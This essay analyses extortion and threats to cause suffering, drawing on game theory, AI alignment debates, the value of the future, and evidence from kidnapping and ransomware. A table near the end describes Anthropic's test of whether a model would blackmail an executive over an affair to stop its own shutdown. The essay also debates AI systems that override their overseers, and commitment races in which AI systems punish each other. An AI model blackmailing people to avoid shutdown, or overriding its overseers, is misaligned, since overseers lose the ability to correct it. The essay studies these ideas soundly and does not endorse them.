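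It's also unclear how much compassion a system would learn from people. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that discussions of AI safety should pay much more attention to systems whose values don't prioritize preventing suffering, because aligning powerful AI with present-day values and practices could preserve our moral blind spots or even lock them in. A system that shared the common indifference to farmed animals, for instance, would be hard to extort by threatening those animals. But people like Bob, and any system that shared his values, would remain vulnerable, and most powerful systems might be indifferent enough to suffering to threaten them.

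### Systems that follow their overseers' intentions

Developers could also avoid giving the system moral values of its own by making it intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its overseers want. Bob's system would then protect his animals because he wants it to. If Alice threatened them, it would ask him whether to pay. The harm to Bob would still be $10,000, so the threat would still give him a reason to pay.

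In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni examine whether intent alignment would prevent AI systems from fighting each other. They concentrate on "unendorsed" conflict, which the overseer would not have approved of on reflection when the system was deployed. This leaves out much of the extortion problem, because if Alice tells her own intent-aligned system to threaten Bob, it does what she wants. The researchers treat conflict that overseers endorse as a problem of human motives.

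Bob's response to the threat is closer to what they study. In their series, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) gives two conditions for an intent-aligned system to enter a conflict that its overseer would reject. The system must lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what its overseer wants, and consulting the overseer must fail to prevent the mistake. The misunderstanding could concern how bad a particular conflict would be, or how the overseer would want to think through a difficult negotiation. Bob's system might correctly estimate how much he cares about animals but fail to predict that he would rather lose 200 of them than become known for paying.

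Consulting its overseers should normally catch such a mistake, especially if the system does so before taking any irreversible action. Clifton and colleagues give several reasons why it might not. The overseers might already have chosen a design that cannot make the commitments or share the information needed to avoid a conflict. The AI system might unintentionally distort its overseers' preferences while advising them. Or a catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct the system. Clifton and colleagues think much of the research on these problems could wait for capable AI assistants, but warn that an assistant could lock its overseers into a bad commitment before anyone had done that research.

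In another discussion on the Forum, a commenter defended corrigible systems, which let their overseers correct them. The commenter argued that if people stay in charge, they can decide how to respond to threats and improve their policy as they learn more. The commenter accepted that a system which resisted threats and overrode human preferences might reduce the chance that anyone carries out a threat. But people would have to work out how to deal with threats before they could build one, and a corrigible system could help them do that too. The commenter also thought that building a system people can't correct is an existential risk in itself.

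Earlier in the same discussion, another participant had pointed out that a system which keeps its overseers comfortable and in control also keeps them available to attack. An extortionist could harm them directly as well as threaten something they care about. Corrigibility also gives Alice a reason to threaten Bob even if his system would have refused to pay, because she knows he can always overrule it. If she knew he couldn't, threatening the animals would gain her nothing. But Bob then couldn't correct the system if it was wrong about which demands to refuse.

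Training can also affect how dangerous a threatener is, even if intent alignment fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AI security systems whose overseers train them together and repeatedly keep whichever earns the higher reward. Each system gains by reducing the other's reward, so both might learn to want to harm other agents' interests. The overseers could avoid encouraging this spite by not making the systems compete, even if they didn't know what goals the systems would end up with. This would make spiteful threateners less likely, but a threatener that was merely indifferent to Bob's animals could still extort him if it found a way to commit to its threat.

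## When would a threat to cause suffering be carried out, and how much would be lost?

If Alice threatens to mistreat 200 animals and Bob pays, she leaves the animals alone. They suffer only if he refuses and she carries out the threat. *Research priorities for preventing threats* asks whether this would ever happen between agents who could predict each other perfectly. If the threatener foresaw that the target would give in, she would never have to carry out the threat, and if she foresaw a refusal, she would have no reason to make the threat.

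A difference in values could therefore make extortion common without causing much suffering. A spiteful threatener might hurt the animals anyway, but an indifferent one would rather have the money. Indifference would lead to large-scale suffering only if some targets refused threateners who were willing to carry out their threats.

### Not knowing how much the target minds

Alice may ask for too much. An invented example shows how often that could happen. Suppose Alice knows only that Bob would pay somewhere between nothing and $10,000 to spare all 200 animals, and that every amount is equally likely. Bob knows the exact amount, *H*, and knows that Alice has bound herself to carry out the threat if he refuses.

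Bob pays if *H* is greater than her demand, *D*. The chance of that is 1 − *D*/10,000, so after allowing for the execution cost *C*, her average profit is

*D*(1 − *D*/10,000) − *C* × *D*/10,000

A higher demand brings in more from a Bob who pays, but makes it more likely that he refuses. Her profit is highest when

*D* = (10,000 − *C*)/2

and the chance that he refuses this demand, so that she carries out the threat, is

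(1 − *C*/10,000)/2

| Execution cost (*C*) | Best demand | Chance of execution | Animals mistreated on average | Alice's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $2,500 | 25% | 50 | $625 |
| $500 | $4,750 | 47.5% | 95 | $2,256 |
| $0 | $5,000 | 50% | 100 | $2,500 |

The formula for the best demand is the same as when Alice didn't know how seriously Bob took her threat. Here Bob believes her completely, but she still carries out the threat almost half the time when doing so costs her $500.

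When carrying out a threat costs the threatener less, she demands more, and the threat is more likely to end in suffering. The top row could describe an Alice who spends the same $500 but would also give up $22.50 to spare each animal. If she stopped caring about the animals, the average number she mistreats would rise from 50 to 95. She would also be more likely to make the threat. If getting Bob's attention cost her $1,000, the threat would be worth making only if she didn't care about the animals. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds in a footnote that a high cost of making threats might lead those who still make them to make larger ones.

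The targets who refuse are those who mind the suffering least. When Alice demands $4,750, a Bob who refuses values avoiding the harm at $2,375 on average. But the animals suffer just as much whether he would have paid $5 or $50 to spare each one, so the harm to the target can be a poor measure of the harm to the victims.

Alice could lower her price. Once Bob refuses $4,750, she knows *H* is less than that, and both of them would do better if he paid her, say, $2,000. But if he expected her to lower the price, he would refuse her first demand even if *H* were $9,000. So she has a reason to commit to the price as well as the threat, and the animals may suffer even when Bob would have paid $4,000 to prevent it.

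The outcome depends heavily on how wide the range is. If Alice knew that *H* was between $6,000 and $10,000, her best demand would be $6,000, and Bob would always pay it. A target whose values are well known might therefore lose more money to extortion, but threats against him would rarely be carried out. This complicates the advice in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* that potential targets might hide or misrepresent their values. Hiding his values could make Bob less attractive to threaten, but anyone who threatened him anyway would be more likely to demand more than he would pay.

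Bob could instead prove how much he minds. He would lose by doing this unconditionally, because Alice would then demand nearly all of *H*. But if she first bound herself to take only half of whatever amount he proved, she would make $2,500 on average instead of $2,256. Bob's average loss would fall from $3,622 to $2,500, and no animals would suffer.

Researchers have studied whether computer agents could make such agreements. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton note that earlier work showed how agents that can inspect each other might avoid several failures of cooperation, but only when neither has private information. They add conditional disclosure to the model because private information is a common obstacle. For an agreement like Alice and Bob's, Bob would also need a way to prove what he values, which people generally lack.

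People and AI systems might find it especially hard to understand each other. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a bargaining model of war to conflict between humanity and AI systems with broadly human abilities. It predicts that the two sides would often misjudge each other because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and humans and AI systems analyse information differently. The paper is about war, but a human making a threat who can't tell what an AI system values, or an AI system that misjudges a human, could also demand more than the target would give up.

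### Incompatible commitments

Even if Alice knows exactly how much Bob minds the suffering, he may have bound himself to refuse before she made her demand. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that agents who look only at expected consequences are both "bullies" and "cowards". They make threats when they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and give in to credible threats unless they have enough reason to worry about their reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does, so each has a reason to commit before the other.

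Kokotajlo compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins, because the other has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash. Committing first isn't enough to prevent this, because an agent that bound itself years earlier could still crash into another that committed itself without knowing.

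Such a collision can happen even if neither side means to extort the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide, early on, to punish bullies severely. One treats any demand for more than Nash's solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. When the two systems meet years later, they go to war.

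The two standards can give different splits. Suppose two agents have $10,000 to divide, but the first has no use for more than $6,000. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each $5,000. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent $3,750 and the second $6,250, which is 62.5% of the most each could get. If the first agent insists on $5,000 and the second has bound itself to punish any demand above $3,750, the second will carry out the punishment over a difference of $1,250.

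Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would see this coming and make better commitments. He replies that the pressure to commit early would push them to act before they had thought the problem through. He also considers the objection that destructive fights and threats are rare among humans, and replies that AI systems could make devastating commitments more easily, by changing their own code, and might have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and isn't certain that the problem is serious.

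Committing to refuse a threat can be sensible even if the threat is sometimes carried out. Suppose Alice will threaten to make animals suffer, which Bob would count as a $10,000 loss, and demand $4,750, unless she notices beforehand that he has committed to refusing. If he doesn't commit, he pays the $4,750. If he does, and there is a 60% chance that she notices in time, she carries out the threat 40% of the time, and he loses $4,000 on average. Bob does better by committing, but the animals then suffer in 40% of cases.

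If carrying out a threat costs Alice $500, she profits as long as at least one in ten of the people she threatens pays, so she may keep making threats even though she sometimes runs into people like Bob.

Both sides may also be trying to influence other people. Baumann mentions that mafia members may gain respect by carrying out threats, and school bullies may gain status. Suppose Alice plans to demand $1,000 from each of ten other people, and mistreating Bob's animals would make each of them ten percentage points more likely to pay. She would gain an extra $1,000 on average, which is twice what the animals cost her. Bob may refuse in order to discourage the same ten people from threatening him. Alice and Bob could both be right about how those people would react, and the animals would suffer as a result.

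### Several threateners at once

Bob may also face the kind of threat auction Baumann describes. If Alice and another threatener, Dan, each demand $6,000 of his $10,000, he can pay only one. If he pays whoever threatens the most suffering, Alice and Dan both have a reason to threaten more animals, since the extra animals cost the winner nothing.

If Alice and Dan each have an even chance of winning the bidding, a threat is profitable on average as long as carrying it out would cost less than the $6,000 demand. At $2.50 per animal, each could bid up to 2,400 animals, and the loser would mistreat all of them. If both would also give up $22.50 to spare each animal, they would stop at 240. Moderate concern would therefore prevent nine-tenths of the suffering. This assumes that Bob keeps minding more as the number of animals grows, and that the loser cannot back out.

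Alice and Dan could also compete by asking for less. If both demands fell to $5,000, Bob could pay both and no animals would suffer, though he would have nothing left. Whether an auction ends in disaster depends on which is easier for the threateners, adding victims or lowering their price.

Baumann doubts that such auctions would work well, because a target facing many threats has more reason to refuse them all. This might discourage threateners from joining an auction, but if several had already bound themselves and Bob refused, they would all carry out their threats.

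### Agents that can predict each other

Better prediction seems to solve all these problems. If Alice could read Bob's mind, she would know how much he minded and whether he had bound himself to refuse. If he had, she would gain nothing by threatening him. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers the extreme case of agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. At first glance, the target should refuse, and the threatener should foresee this and make no threat.

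Baumann replies that the threatener could just as plausibly commit first, in a way the target can verify. The target would then foresee that the threatener would follow through, and would give in. Baumann finds no obvious solution even in this special case, and thinks it is unclear whether better prediction helps the threatener or the target.

His reply undermines the claim that prediction would protect Bob's money, but it doesn't suggest there would be more suffering. The animals are safe if Alice predicts that Bob will refuse, or if Bob predicts that she will carry out her threat. They suffer only if each commits without taking the other's commitment into account.

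A reader's comment on *Research priorities for preventing threats* explains how a threat could be carried out even if perfect prediction were possible. Alice could make her commitment to threaten Bob credible by declining to read his source code, because she then could not find out that he always refuses. Bob could likewise commit to refusing without reading her code. If both chose to remain ignorant, neither could back down, like two drivers in a game of chicken who have both thrown out their steering wheels. The commenter adds that real AI systems are likely to be so complicated that reading their code might not prove much.

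An advanced AI system might also be able to predict people accurately while remaining opaque to them. Baumann reports an argument that this would favour the people, because the system would see any commitment they made and have to adapt to it, whereas they could not see its commitments. A person who was truly determined to refuse threats might therefore be safe from extortion by such a system, and one who was truly determined to carry out a threat could extort it.

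An agent's decision theory also matters. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action will cause. Bob could safely ignore such an agent's threats unless it could commit itself to carrying them out. Other decision theories also take into account that similar agents tend to make similar choices. Baumann suggests that an agent following one of these theories might refrain from extortion because deciding to extort others would make it more likely that others had decided to extort it.

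He adds that this reason for restraint is weaker for an agent that is confident it will only make threats and never face them. An agent indifferent to suffering can be confident of this for threats of suffering, because nobody can use them against it. It would still have to worry about threats to things it values.

DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he finds several common arguments for this conclusion uncompelling and thinks they seem overconfident. Both judgements are reasonable, because better prediction would probably make executed threats rarer without ruling them out. Even rare ones could matter if each did enough damage.

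### What executed threats would do to the value of the future

MacAskill and Moorhouse examine how carrying out threats would affect the chance of a "mostly-great" future, one at least half as good as the best humanity could feasibly achieve. Forethought concludes that executed threats could destroy most of such a future's value or make it worse than extinction.

A footnote in MacAskill's *Better Futures* gives an example in which threateners use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst threats possible, and everyone else uses the other 99% to do as much good as possible. If a unit of resources spent on threats does as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98% of its maximum. If harm is weighted 100 times as heavily, the future is worth 99 − 100 = −1%, slightly worse than nothing. The table extends this calculation to other weights and to a future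 in which executed threats use 10% of resources.

| Weight of bads relative to goods | 1% of resources go to executed threats | 10% of resources go to executed threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 80% |
| 4 | 95% | 50% |
| 10 | 89% | −10% |
| 100 | −1% | −910% |

Someone can use a high weight without holding an unusual moral view. Forethought points out that some bads may take far fewer resources to create than any goods that would make up for them. Someone who thought suffering mattered ten times as much as happiness, and took a tenth of the resources to produce, would use a weight of 100.

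MacAskill estimates in draft work that bads should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods, given uncertainty about which moral view is right. With those weights, spending 1% of resources on executed threats would lower the value of the future by 5 to 11 percentage points. That loss is small compared with the value of a perfect future, but it could wipe out all the value MacAskill expects the future to have. His best guess in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, which largely sets s-risks aside, is that a future in which humanity survives will be worth 5–10% of the best feasible one on average.

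The 1% figure is an illustration, and Forethought doesn't estimate how much would go to executed threats. In the example with the hidden *H*, an indifferent Alice spends $237.50 on average to carry out her threat, which is about 1.2% of the $20,000 that she and Bob own together. One such threat for every pair of people would be enough to reach 1%. But most people today never make such a threat, and nobody knows whether powerful AI systems would.

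The arithmetic also assumes that every executed threat is as bad as possible on the moral view in question. A threatener chooses a harm that the target hates, so the threat may be close to the worst possible on the target's view but hardly matter on other views. If Alice smashed Annie's shrine, then on a view where only suffering matters, Annie's distress would be almost all that was bad about it.

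### Limits on how good or bad things can be

In the calculation so far, twice as many resources can always do twice as much good. Some moral views are bounded above, meaning there is a limit to how good the future can be. For these views, the effect of executed threats depends on whether the view subtracts bads from goods before or after applying the limit. Forethought calls the first method joint aggregation and the second separate aggregation.

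Suppose the limit is 100 units of value, and the future contains 1,000 units of goods and 150 of bads. Under joint aggregation, the total is 850, which is above the limit, so the future is worth the maximum of 100. Under separate aggregation, the goods count for only 100 against 150 of bads, so the future is worth −50. If the bads also had a limit of 100, the future would be worth zero.

Forethought uses these distinctions to judge how likely a mostly-great future would be if executed threats used a small but meaningful share of resources:

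| Limit on how good the future can be | How the view counts bads | Mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Jointly with goods, without giving them much more weight | Likely |
| Yes | Jointly with goods, at a much higher weight | Unlikely |
| Yes | Separately, with a limit at least as large as the one on goods | Unlikely, since the future would be worth zero at most |
| Yes | Separately, with no limit or a much larger one than for goods | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing |
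| No | Without giving them much more weight than goods | Uncertain |
| No | At a much higher weight than goods | Unlikely |

Forethought would still doubt that trade could produce a mostly-great future on views that put no upper limit on value, even if nobody made threats, so executed threats are not the main reason for the "uncertain" verdict. On views that do set a limit, it is much more optimistic if threats can be prevented.

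Since most of these views are sensitive to executed threats, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that we should try hard to prevent them, even at some cost. MacAskill still suspects that making good futures better is generally more important than working on s-risks. He expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad things, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. He says he is far from certain about this.

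Threats could still be damaging even if there were objective moral truths, because extortion doesn't require a moral mistake. Forethought argues that people could agree about what is right without being motivated to act on it. Alice might sincerely believe that it is wrong to hurt animals and still threaten to hurt them to get money. One reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether threats would be as damaging if there were objective moral truths. More intelligent agents might become better at judging how confident to be in their moral views, and perhaps have less to fight over.

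### The cost of giving in

Targets also lose whatever they pay, so extortion can do damage even if nobody carries out a threat. In the hidden-*H* example with an execution cost of $500, Bob loses an average of $2,494 by paying and $1,128 from executed threats, so paying accounts for about two-thirds of his loss. The animals suffer only when Alice carries out the threat, but the money Bob pays her might otherwise have prevented suffering elsewhere.

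For the world as a whole, a payment is less wasteful than an executed threat because the money still exists. The loss depends on what the threatener does with the money. Suppose people with the correct moral view control 10% of all resources, they could always do more good with more resources, and nothing anyone else does has any value. Without threats, the future would be worth 10% of its maximum. If extortionists took half of these people's resources, the future would be worth 5%.

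Executed threats that used 1% of all resources would subtract another percentage point if bads and goods had equal weight, and 10 points if bads had ten times the weight. In this example, giving in does more damage than executed threats unless bads count more than five times as much as goods. But on a bounded view that reaches its limit with only 2% of resources, supporters could give up half of what they owned without making the future any worse.

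Payments can also fund more threats. If Bob gives Alice $4,750, she can afford to mistreat another 1,900 animals, and she can threaten the next person with doing so.

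## What do kidnapping, ransomware and tests of AI models show?

Most of the amounts so far have been invented, and there is no known case of anyone simulating suffering minds to extort an altruist. But kidnappers and ransomware gangs live off harms that their targets mind far more than they do. The AI company Anthropic has also tested whether language models would resort to blackmail in a simulated office. The quantities in the model have rough counterparts in all three cases:

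| | Kidnapping | Ransomware | Anthropic's blackmail test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (*H*) | What relatives, employers or a government would give up to save the hostage | What the owner would pay to get the files back | What an executive would give up to keep an affair secret |
| Execution cost (*C*) | The loss of any later ransom, and a greater risk of capture or retaliation | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
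| Demand (*D*) | Money, the release of prisoners or other concessions | Money, often in Bitcoin | Cancelling a plan to shut the model down |
| Shared concern (α) | Near zero if the captors only want money, and perhaps negative if they hate the hostage's country | Near zero | Unknown |

### Hostages

Kidnapping resembles Alice's threat to the animals because the hostage suffers and somebody else, sometimes a stranger, pays. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, recalls that churches in American ports once collected "redemption money" to buy back sailors from the Barbary pirates of North Africa. Many of the donors had presumably never met the sailors. Like Bob, they paid because they cared what would happen to someone else.

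Captors can make a lot of money from this concern. In the 1970s, the Tupamaros, a guerrilla group in Uruguay, needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, according to Jenkins. Guerrillas in Argentina could raise more than that from a single kidnapping. The Argentine government had refused to make concessions, so the guerrillas began holding company executives for ransom instead. Their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

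Whether paying ransoms leads to more kidnappings is disputed. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, used a statistical model to find dates when the usual rate of kidnapping changed. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries with a record of making concessions. They estimated that terrorists' success in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013. Sandler said in Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, that a government which gives in to get one hostage back can expect terrorists to take about one more.

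The groups of countries differed less than their stated policies suggest. Jenkins reports the study's finding that, from 2001 to 2013, kidnappers won concessions in 23.8% of cases involving citizens of the ten conceding countries and 10.7% of cases involving Americans. Alice needed a chance of payment above 1/(1 + *r*₁), where *r*₁ is the demand divided by what she would lose if refused. If we apply that rule to kidnappers, those who seize citizens of the conceding countries break even when the demand is 3.2 times what they lose if the kidnapping fails, and those who seize Americans break even at 8.3 times. Where the police are weak, a multimillion-dollar demand could easily exceed either multiple, so kidnapping Americans might still be profitable.

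*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the think tank New America, reached the opposite conclusion about deterrence. It compiled public reports on 1,185 Westerners taken hostage abroad since 2001 by terrorists, militants and pirates. The United States, which has a strict policy against concessions, had the most citizens taken, with 225. Italy had 148, France 143 and Britain, whose policy is similar to the American one, 137. The paper found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken, and attributed most kidnappings to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

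### Why the two studies disagree

These totals can't show whether refusing to pay deters kidnappers, because they aren't adjusted for how many people from each country the kidnappers could reach. If three times as many Americans as French people were in dangerous places, each French person ran nearly twice an American's risk of being kidnapped. Jenkins mentions the large number of Americans and Britons abroad, and opposition to their governments' foreign policies, as possible reasons why the two countries top the list.

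Brandt and his colleagues instead asked how many more kidnappings there would have been under a different policy. The increase could be large even for the country with the most hostages. Horner, describing their study, reported that 84 Americans had been kidnapped since 2001, more than from any other country. If concessions had raised that number by 87%, about 157 Americans would have been kidnapped. Sandler expected Americans to remain the main target whatever their government did, because terrorists also kidnap for publicity.

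The studies also count different events. New America's 225 American hostages include people captured by pirates, while Brandt and his colleagues analysed politically motivated kidnappings. Jenkins used the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 94 Americans kidnapped from 2000 to 2016. With numbers this small, a few mass abductions can change the ranking of countries. Turkey ranked first in a study for West Point by Loertscher and Milton (2015), which Jenkins summarises, partly because two incidents accounted for 77 of its hostages.

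This evidence doesn't prove that Brandt and his colleagues are right about cause and effect. Al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French colonies in North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. The spread of these kidnappers could have increased both the number of European hostages and the number of ransoms, even if the ransoms didn't attract any of them. Jenkins also doubts that kidnappers always know a victim's nationality beforehand. Loertscher and Milton found that many abductions were opportunistic, and saw no discernible rise in kidnappings of French citizens despite France's reputation for paying ransoms.

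It is also hard to know who pays ransoms. A review of 20 countries, described by Insight Threat Intelligence, a firm that studies terrorist financing, found that what countries said publicly about ransoms often differed from what they did privately. A kidnapper who hears that a government never pays may still hope for money from the hostage's family or employer.

Jenkins thinks the two sets of findings have not been reconciled. He finds the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusing them deters it, though he admits to being on "soft ground". Concessions could encourage kidnapping even if refusals do little to deter it, provided that kidnappers learn from ransoms that kidnapping is profitable but then seize whichever foreigners they can find. Ransoms paid by one country would then make kidnapping more common for everybody, and refusing to pay would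 do little to protect a country's own citizens.

### What happens when the target refuses

The studies agree much more about what happens to hostages after capture. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union, excluding Britain, but only 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. The Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria. It murdered three of its four American hostages there, and the fourth died in captivity.

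This fits the idea that threateners carry out their threats against targets who refuse, but refusal may not be the whole explanation. According to the West Point figures, jihadists murdered 32% of their British hostages and other kidnappers murdered 6% of theirs, although the British government's policy was the same in both cases. Jenkins suggests that some of the other kidnappers wanted cash and got it from private payers. He also thinks hatred of the United States partly explains why jihadists killed so many Americans. For those captors, α may have been negative, which would mean that killing a hostage was partly a reward in itself.

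Some captors gain from a killing in other ways. They may kill one hostage to make the families of the others pay faster, or to attract recruits. Jenkins adds that terrorists sometimes make demands they know a government will reject, so that they can murder the hostage and blame the government. Such a demand only looks like extortion, because the captors don't expect to be paid. The high death rate among American hostages is therefore weak evidence of how often a purely indifferent threatener would carry out a threat.

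France is a useful comparison because it changed its policy in 2010, when it resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's data, 12 came after the first of these rescue attempts. But several of those deaths resulted from rescue attempts or were reprisals for raids, so we can't attribute them all to unpaid ransoms.

### The cost to the kidnapper matters more than the difference in concern

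Kidnapping for ransom is common only in some places, even though families everywhere love their relatives more than criminals do. This suggests that a difference in how much people mind a harm is not enough to cause extortion. In some years kidnappers took more than 2,000 people in Colombia alone. Families in the United States also routinely pay ransoms, but Jenkins reports that ordinary criminals there seldom try kidnapping because they are likely to be caught and severely punished. He concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their gangs reduces kidnapping more than anything else. This supports the suggestion in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that the threat of prosecution may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare.

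In Baumann's button game, Alice lost $500 only if Bob refused, but a kidnapper can be punished even after a successful negotiation. In Brazil, guerrillas obtained the release of 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador the following year. The government then launched a massive crackdown, and Jenkins says the guerrillas lost the war despite winning every negotiation.

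Suppose Alice expected to lose another $2,000 to the police whether or not Bob paid. She would then lose money by demanding $1,000, even if he were certain to pay. The threat ratio *t* would still be 20 if we counted only the losses she added by pressing the button, so a high *t* isn't enough to make extortion worthwhile.

Ransoms may also fund more violence. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a study that compared attacks by two jihadist groups in West Africa between 2017 and 2023. In some cases, but not all, ransom payments led to more attacks in the short term. The researchers say they couldn't easily rule out other sources of money or unexpected events as explanations.

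### Files that only their owner wants

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can demand money for the key. The files may be very valuable to their owner even if they are useless to the attacker. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) treats ransomware as a form of kidnapping and adapts the game theorist Reinhard Selten's model of hostage-taking.

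If Bob refuses, Alice has to spend $500 to hurt the animals. A ransomware gang, however, has already locked the files and can carry out its threat by doing nothing, so it can easily convince victims that it will. It has to do more work only if the victim pays, because it then has to supply the key and perhaps help the victim use it.

Once the gang has the files, any payment that covers the cost of returning them is better for it than nothing, so a victim who knows this can still offer very little. In Selten's model, the gang can get a larger ransom only if the victim fears that the gang will respond to a low offer by destroying the files, even against its own interest.

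Suppose Bob's files are worth $10,000 to him and the gang has no fear of arrest. If he offers less than the demand, the chance that he loses the files is

*k* × (1 − offer/demand)

where *k* measures how dangerous the gang seems. With *k* at 0.5, offering half the demand means a 25% chance of losing everything. The last dollar of a full payment reduces this risk by *k*/*D*, and losing the files would leave Bob worse off by *H* − *D* than paying in full. He therefore pays in full as long as *k*(*H* − *D*)/*D* is at least 1. The highest demand he will meet is

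*D* = *kH*/(1 + *k*)

The demand is zero if *k* is 0, about $909 if *k* is 0.1, and $3,333 if *k* is 0.5. As *k* approaches 1, the demand approaches $5,000, or half the harm. Nash's model gives the same amount for an extortionist who can carry out her threat for free.

The formula implies that Bob pays in full as long as Baumann's ratio *r*₂, which is *D*/(*H* − *D*), is no higher than *k*. Baumann's condition that *r*₂ should be below 1 is therefore about right for a gang that seems as dangerous as this model allows, but too loose for one that seems reasonable.

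Cartwright and colleagues suggest that a gang could get nearly the whole $10,000 by refusing to consider counter-offers. The formula doesn't allow this, since *k* can't exceed 1 and the demand can't exceed half the harm. A gang that really could bind itself to one price would be playing a different game, like Schelling's driver.

### Why a gang needs to keep its word

Victims would soon stop paying an extortionist who took the money and kept the files. In the model, the ability to cheat is enough to make ransomware unprofitable if cheating saves the gang enough trouble, because victims foresee it and don't pay. Real gangs have responded by building reputations and even offering customer service. Cartwright and colleagues mention that one type of ransomware, CryptoWall, became known for returning files, and that the University of Calgary got its files back after paying $20,000.

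According to survey estimates in Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright (2020), *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences*, only about two-thirds of those who paid the makers of CryptoLocker, an early and successful type of ransomware, recovered their files. If Bob expected a one-third chance of losing his files even after paying, the most he would pay would also fall by a third, from almost $5,000 to about $3,333. A threatener gains from seeming willing to destroy the files of victims who don't pay, but loses if victims doubt that paying will get their files back.

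This may be harder to achieve with threats of suffering. A ransomware victim can check whether the gang kept its word by trying to open the files, but if Alice promised not to run a simulation of suffering minds, Bob might have no way to tell whether she had kept hers.

### Setting the price

Hernandez-Castro and colleagues treat a ransomware gang as a monopolist that sells victims their own files. Because attacking another computer costs almost nothing, the gang's main decision is how much ransom to demand. The researchers asked 149 people at the University of Kent, whose average age was 24, how much they would pay to recover lost files and how much compensation they would want for losing them.

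According to the calculation, the gang would make the most money by demanding about £950, even though only about 10% of victims would pay. It would earn £99 per victim on average, compared with about £60 if it demanded £150, which more than 40% would pay. Refusals are even more common here than when Alice didn't know how much Bob cared, because a few people in the survey valued their files very highly and most did not. The gang earns more by setting its demand for those few, even though everyone else then loses their files.

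A higher ransom also does more damage. The researchers estimated an average loss of £250 per victim at a demand of £950, compared with £140 at a demand of £300.

These figures depend heavily on which answers the researchers used. On average, respondents would pay only £103 to recover their files but wanted £719 in compensation for losing them. The £950 figure comes from the compensation answers. Only a fifth of respondents said they would pay as much as £100, so a gang that demanded £950 might collect from far fewer than 10% of them. The researchers argue that the true value of the files is probably closer to the compensation figure, but a gang can collect only what people will pay. The researchers describe the survey as a demonstration of the method and don't claim that it represents the wider population.

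In the kidnapping model, a gang can also do better with a high demand when it doesn't know what each victim would pay. Suppose losing their files would cost a quarter of victims $10,000 and the rest $2,000, and *k* is 0.5. The gang could demand $667 and collect it from everyone, or demand $3,333 and collect it from a quarter of them, for an average of $833 per victim. The higher demand brings in more money, but three-quarters of the victims lose their files. If the gang could tell the two groups apart, it would charge each group a price that group would pay, and no victim would lose their files.

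Some ransomware gangs have tried to find out what a target values and set their demand accordingly. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues report that the ransomware GandCrab adjusted its demand to the types of files it found and the size of the victim's database. Another type, Shade, let criminals spy on a victim's finances before they set the ransom. But the researchers found that most gangs still set ransoms rather haphazardly, so the best demand in the model is partly a forecast of what gangs will learn to do.

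Records of actual payments are too poor to test the model properly. Estimates of the share of CryptoLocker victims who paid range from 2% to 40%. Conservative estimates of its makers' income range from $300,000 to over $1 million, but a single Bitcoin address linked to it received coins worth more than $200 million. A low payment rate also doesn't show that an attack has failed, because the best strategy may be to make a demand that most victims refuse.

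### Different owners or different morals?

Ransomware supports the claim that threats benefit the threatener when the target minds the harm far more, but it gives less support to the claim that moral differences cause extortion. A gang member might love his own family photographs as much as the victim loves hers. He is indifferent to hers because they belong to someone else, just as Alice was indifferent to Bob's money in the original button game.

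Ransomware attacks on hospitals are closer to a threat of suffering, since patients may be harmed if doctors can't use their records or equipment. *Beyond the Bottom Line*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes ransomware groups as ruthless for directly targeting hospitals and other healthcare providers during the coronavirus pandemic. In interviews for RUSI's *Ransomware*, victims and the people who help them respond to attacks described physical and psychological harm as well as financial loss. A hospital manager may pay mainly to protect patients. But the attackers may have chosen hospitals because they had weak security or needed their computers back quickly, so the attacks don't prove that hospitals were targeted for their compassion.

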